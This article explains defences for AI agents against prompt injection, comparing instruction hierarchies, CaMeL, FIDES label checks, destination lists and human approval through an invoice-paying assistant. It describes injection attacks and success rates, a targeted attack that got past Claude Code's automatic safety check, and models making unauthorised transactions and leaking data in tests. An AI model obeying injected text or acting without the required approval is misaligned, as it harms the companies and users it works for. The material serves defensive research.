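Wallace and colleagues proposed the first training method for this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because the models gave a stranger's text as much authority as the developer's. They used invented examples of conflicts to train GPT-3.5 to follow a ranking with three levels. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), later published methods stopped at three or four levels. That paper trains five, and its method accounts for how serious each violation is.

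Developers have since automated much of this training. OpenAI built an attacker model called GPT-Red, used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.79% resistance on OpenAI's own automated tests of indirect injection, up from 96.23%. OpenAI trained and tested the model with the same approach, so results from other attackers are more informative.

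Ranking instructions also helps only when two of them conflict. If an invoice simply states a false account number, the model has no lower-ranked instruction to reject.

### How often attacks succeed now

The Astra card includes an outside test in which the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its earlier competitions. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 test, used realistic office tasks with attacks based on ones the company's researchers had found in real products. Digital Applied (2026) reports a result from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Fable 5, in which the attacker adapted to the model.

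| Model | Kind of work | Attacks | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Office tasks | Scenarios based on known attacks | 5 | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Office tasks | Scenarios based on known attacks | 5 | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Office tasks | Scenarios based on known attacks | 5 | 10.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | Office tasks | Scenarios based on known attacks | 5 | 33.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and computer use | Fixed set from competitions | 15 | 8.5% |
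| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adapted to the model | 200 | 0.41% |

Only the first four rows can be compared with one another, and the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is within the margin of error. PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks, so it has a reason to look for attacks that work. Still, models differ widely and are improving. On Gray Swan's test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 27.0% of scenarios, about three times as often as Astra.

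Prompt injection is much more likely to succeed when an attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's failure rate on a Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The risk also depends on the kind of work the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen with extended thinking on, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 86% after ten, so some scenarios must be much easier to attack than others.

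Experts can read the same document and disagree about whether a model has improved. Anthropic's June 2026 system card reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, while Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded from the card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Both can be right, because the card covers several tests and Mythos 5 did worse than one of its predecessors on some of them.

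In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each, and defeated most of them. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes attacks on a Claude Code mode that replaces approval prompts with an automatic safety check. The mode became the default in mid-August. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample.

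A better model will mean fewer incidents, and the company should prefer one. But it should plan for the model to be misled sometimes.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Researchers have used *AgentDojo* (2024), the benchmark on which Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys, to compare many of the designs that limit a misled agent. Its 629 security test cases are set in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker, and includes the attacker's text in something the agent will read. Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

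In some respects, AgentDojo makes defences look better than they are. Its attacks come from fixed templates, and the user's request fully describes most of its tasks, so an agent can usually complete them while ignoring any instructions in documents. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which includes longer tasks in which instructions from outsiders are sometimes helpful.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan in advance

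Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Willison's "Dual LLM" idea of keeping the model that plans away from untrusted text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the design works as follows:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request, and writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the results as variables, which the planning model doesn't read.
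3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, it calls a second model to extract it. This model has no tools.
4. Each value carries labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before every tool call, the software compares the labels with the company's policy, and stops the call if they don't comply.

For the invoice assistant, the plan might be to fetch the email, extract the invoice number and amount, look up the supplier's account in the ledger and draft a payment. The invoice cannot add a step to this plan, but it can affect the values used in its steps. If the plan includes a reply to the contact address on the invoice, whoever wrote the invoice chooses where the reply goes, which the labels are meant to catch.

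*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its label checks switched off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack. In one task, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Without the checks, the planning model wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any of the agent's tools, so the file's author could still choose the steps.

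CaMeL's separation can also fail when several agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) gives an example in which an instruction hidden in a database reaches a second agent through a message from the first. If the second agent's planning model reads the message directly, the instruction can change its plan. A company that gives its calendar tools to a separate agent would therefore need its agents to send the labels along with their messages.

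### FIDES: labels that spread through the context

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. The agent can decide what to do one step at a time, like an ordinary agent, while software tracks two labels for everything in its context. One label shows whether the material is trusted, and the other lists who may read it.

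When the model writes something, the result inherits the labels of everything it was reading. A single untrusted source makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result:

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If the clerk, the manager and the auditor may read a ledger record, and the clerk, the manager and a supplier may read an email, only the clerk and the manager may read a summary of both.

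Labels that spread this way soon make an agent useless, because once it has read one outside email, everything it writes is labeled untrusted and the software blocks any important action. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have a second model, which has no tools, answer a question about it. It can also read the variable itself, which tightens the limits on what it can do next.

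The second model's answer is still untrusted, but the company can restrict it to "yes" or "no" and let the agent act on it. An attacker can then make the answer false but can't put an instruction in it. This method would work for checking whether an invoice replaces an earlier one. A summary is riskier because an email could cause the second model to leave it blank, and FIDES wouldn't detect this.

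Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so FIDES doesn't protect against a vendor that hides instructions in one. The company still has to review and pin the descriptions. The FIDES guarantee also covers only data the agent sends directly, so someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may be able to work out a little about what it read.

### One label check, step by step

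Suppose an invoice arrives from outside and asks the assistant to send another supplier's bank details to an address that the invoice supplies. The model is fooled and proposes the email. The software examines three things:

| Part of the call | Where it came from | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision to send | A context that includes the invoice | No | Not relevant |
| The recipient's address | The invoice | No | Not relevant |
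| The bank details | The ledger | Yes | Accounts staff |

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for tools that send data out. The software permits the call if only trusted material led to it, or if every recipient may read the data. Here the call fails the first test because the decision and the address both depend on the invoice, and it fails the second because the recipient isn't on the accounts staff. The software therefore blocks the email, even if the model has treated the request as genuine.

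The same check allows ordinary work. If the clerk asks the assistant to confirm a payment to a supplier, the decision comes from the clerk and the address from the ledger, so the email goes out. The company can also require that the account number for every payment come from a trusted source, so that the software accepts a number from the ledger and rejects one copied from the invoice.

The amount is harder to restrict because it comes from the invoice, which is untrusted. A policy that refused untrusted amounts would block every payment, so the company has to allow them, and an inflated bill will pass the check. Catching one requires comparing the invoice with the purchase order.

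The check also depends on correct labels. If someone marks a whole ledger record as trusted, any text a supplier wrote in it becomes trusted too. Costa and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by marking as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

### How many tasks the agents still complete

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

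| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

In this benchmark, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without label checks and 21 against FIDES without them, so hiding untrusted text removed most of the risk. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. However, FIDES completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent.

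Some of that loss came from the model, GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or opened variables it didn't need. When Costa and colleagues replaced it with o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's score in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%. Current models are far stronger than o1 and would probably lose less. Other failures were by design, such as in a banking task that required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

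Papers disagree about how much usefulness an agent loses under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at writing plans. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that task success collapsed in its reruns when the label checks were on. The difference may come from how strict the policies were. The second paper also reports that a newer design, Randori, achieved near-perfect security while completing about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. If other researchers can reproduce that result, the loss of usefulness comes mostly from the early designs rather than from labels themselves.

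### Tasks that take instructions from documents

Some tasks can't be planned from the user's request alone. A programmer may tell an agent to set up a project by following its README file, and a clerk may ask the invoice assistant to do whatever a customer's email requires. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 published defences in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and judged that 34 could not support such tasks. Those 34 treat only the user's words as legitimate instructions, even when the user has told the agent to follow someone else's.

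Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark in which the right action depends on what the agent reads, and used it to test eight defences with GPT-4o-mini. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use, and Melon, which checks whether an action serves the user's task, nearly eliminated attacks that made the agent call the wrong tool. Neither did much better than no defence when the attack changed an account number, faked the condition in an "if" instruction or distorted a calculation. In those cases the agent used a permitted tool in a normal way, and only the reason for the action was wrong.

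Here too, stronger security meant fewer completed tasks or slower runs. With Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of the tasks, and it ran faster than the undefended agent partly because it stopped early. With Task Shield, another defence, it took about three times as long as the undefended agent. Defences that only reworded or marked the text added almost no overhead but provided almost no protection. The exact figures may not carry over to other setups, because the test used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, and didn't include CaMeL or FIDES.

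The underlying difficulty does apply to label systems. *The LLMbda Calculus* compared four of them and found that the same few cases remained unsolved. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document. CaMeL is explicitly not designed to protect against this case. The software can establish that the document is untrusted, but the user has asked the agent to rely on it anyway.

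When an agent pays invoices, the company can limit how much an invoice influences the payment by taking as many details as possible from records it controls. If the account number comes from the ledger and the purchase order sets a maximum amount, the invoice affects little more than when the company pays. A person still needs to approve new suppliers.

### The Rule of Two and lists of destinations

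Few companies can rebuild their agents around labels, especially if they buy the agents as finished products. Simpler rules are somewhat less precise but much easier to apply.

Meta's Rule of Two allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or communicate externally. The invoice assistant has all three, so the rule requires it to be supervised. Giving the email to a separate sub-agent would satisfy the rule only if the sub-agent's reply can't contain an instruction. A reviewer can easily apply the rule on paper before anyone writes code, but it excludes many useful assistants. Like the lethal trifecta, it also permits an agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files, as long as the agent has no private data.

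A list of permitted destinations stopped every leak in the link-preview tests by Lan and colleagues, but the attacks in EchoLeak and other real cases got around such lists. Someone also has to maintain the list, and the assistant can't write to a new supplier until that person adds the address.

Like a credential broker, a list checks where data is going without considering what the data is. The table compares a list with label checks and human approval in four cases:

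| What the misled assistant tries | List of destinations | Label checks | Approval by the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email bank details to an unknown address | Blocks it | Block it | Works if the clerk notices the address |
| Email one supplier's prices to another supplier's usual address | Allows it | Block it | Works if the clerk reads the message |
| Pay an account number that appears only on the invoice | Blocks it, if the list covers accounts | Block it | Works if the clerk compares the number with the ledger |
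| Pay an inflated amount to the right account | Allows it | Allow it | Works if the clerk knows what the company ordered |

The list fails in the second case because both suppliers are on it. A separate list for each task would help a company that can't add labels. While handling one supplier's invoice, the assistant could write only to that supplier and the clerk, and load only that supplier's records.

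### Human approval

Of these measures, only approval could stop the inflated bill, but it depends on a person paying attention. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests can lead to confirmation fatigue. An attacker can also word an email so that the action looks reasonable to the person approving it. Anthropic replaced Claude Code's approval prompts with an automatic check, which avoids the fatigue, but Rehberger's attack shows that the check can fail too.

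Software should determine when an agent needs the user's approval, because a model left to decide for itself will sometimes act without asking. OpenAI gave its models a policy on when to stop and get approval, and tested them in simulated workplaces that it had deliberately made confusing. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra's rate of leaking data didn't improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). The policy is worth including, but a payment system that releases money only with the clerk's login is a much stronger control.

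Labels can make approval more useful by reducing the number of requests. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label systems. They counted a task as failed if the agent needed a person's permission, while the unprotected agents in the same comparison could act as though a person had approved everything. Kolluri and colleagues instead measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals each:

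TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals / all tasks

Suppose the assistant successfully processes 80 invoices without help, 15 with one approval each and five with three approvals each. Its TCR@0 is 80% and its TCR@1 is 95%, and the clerk answers 30 requests in total. A company can use these figures to decide whether its staff have time for the checks.

On AgentDojo, adding label checks to an ordinary agent cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss of completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose model takes the policies into account when planning. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The runs included no attacks, and the researchers assumed that the person would approve every request in a successful run, so the results don't measure how often a real clerk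 would catch a bad request.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. In the paper's example, an email contains a to-do list with ten items. If the user vouches for the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again. This saves nine interruptions, but one careless answer authorises ten actions, and the email may contain text that the user can't see. Vouching seems reasonable for a colleague's to-do list but not for a stranger's invoice.

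Before approving a payment, the clerk needs to see the facts that would expose a fraud, which the model's description may leave out. The approval screen should take the account number directly from the payment request and show it beside the one in the ledger. If the two match and the amount agrees with the purchase order, the clerk has little to check. If the account numbers differ, the clerk should call the supplier on a phone number the company already had, because the one on the invoice may belong to the attacker.
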